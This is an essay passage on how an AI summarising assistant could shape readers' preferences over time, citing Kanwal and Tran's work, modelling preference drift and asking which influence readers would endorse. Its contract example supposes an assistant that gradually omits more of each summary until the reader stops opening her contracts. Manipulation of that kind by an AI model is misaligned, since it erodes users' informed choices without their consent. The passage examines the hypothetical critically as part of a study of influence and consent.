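The assistant may also cause a change in someone's choices. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* supports its claim that interaction partly creates preferences by citing research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preference had been weak or uncertain. Asking about a preference can also shape it, because people often form a preference when asked, and the wording of the question affects the result. In a classic experiment, more people favoured a medical treatment when researchers described its results as survival rates rather than death rates.

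Suppose a reader picks a short summary over a long one half the time, and each month her chance of picking the length the assistant usually sends moves a tenth of the way to 100%. After a year, she will pick the short one 86% of the time if the assistant has sent only short summaries, and 14% of the time if it has sent only long ones. In both cases the assistant's records would seem to confirm its initial guess, and a method that allowed for changing values would track the drift without identifying its cause.

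The assistant could detect this influence by varying the usual length at random between similar readers and checking whether their preferences diverged. The test would show how much the assistant affects people, though not whether the effect is bad.

An assistant can't avoid having some influence on people's values. Kanwal and Tran point out that tools and media have always directed people's attention and so affected what they want. Schools and public health campaigns try to change preferences deliberately, often with wide approval. An assistant that stuck to a reader's first picks would influence her too, by making it easier to stay the same. Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to govern how a system affects people's values over time, with standards that include protecting people from manipulation and checking whether they endorse the changes on reflection. This is risky because a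 developer who decides which changes count as improvements has more power over readers than one who only follows their picks.

It is harder to determine which kinds of influence people would endorse. Suppose an assistant gradually includes more of the exceptions in its contract summaries, and after a year the reader has learned to look for them herself. She would probably have agreed to this at the start, and she may be glad of it afterwards. If the assistant instead left out a little more each month until she no longer opened the contracts she signs, she might be just as satisfied, but she would probably have refused if someone had described the plan in advance.

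Her satisfaction afterwards is weak evidence, since the influence may have produced it. Accepting only her agreement beforehand would sometimes be too strict, because people cannot always appreciate something before they learn about it. An assistant could ask her both before and after, and explain what it had been doing. Readers would still give different answers, since someone who only wants to save time might see even the helpful lessons about contracts as an intrusion.
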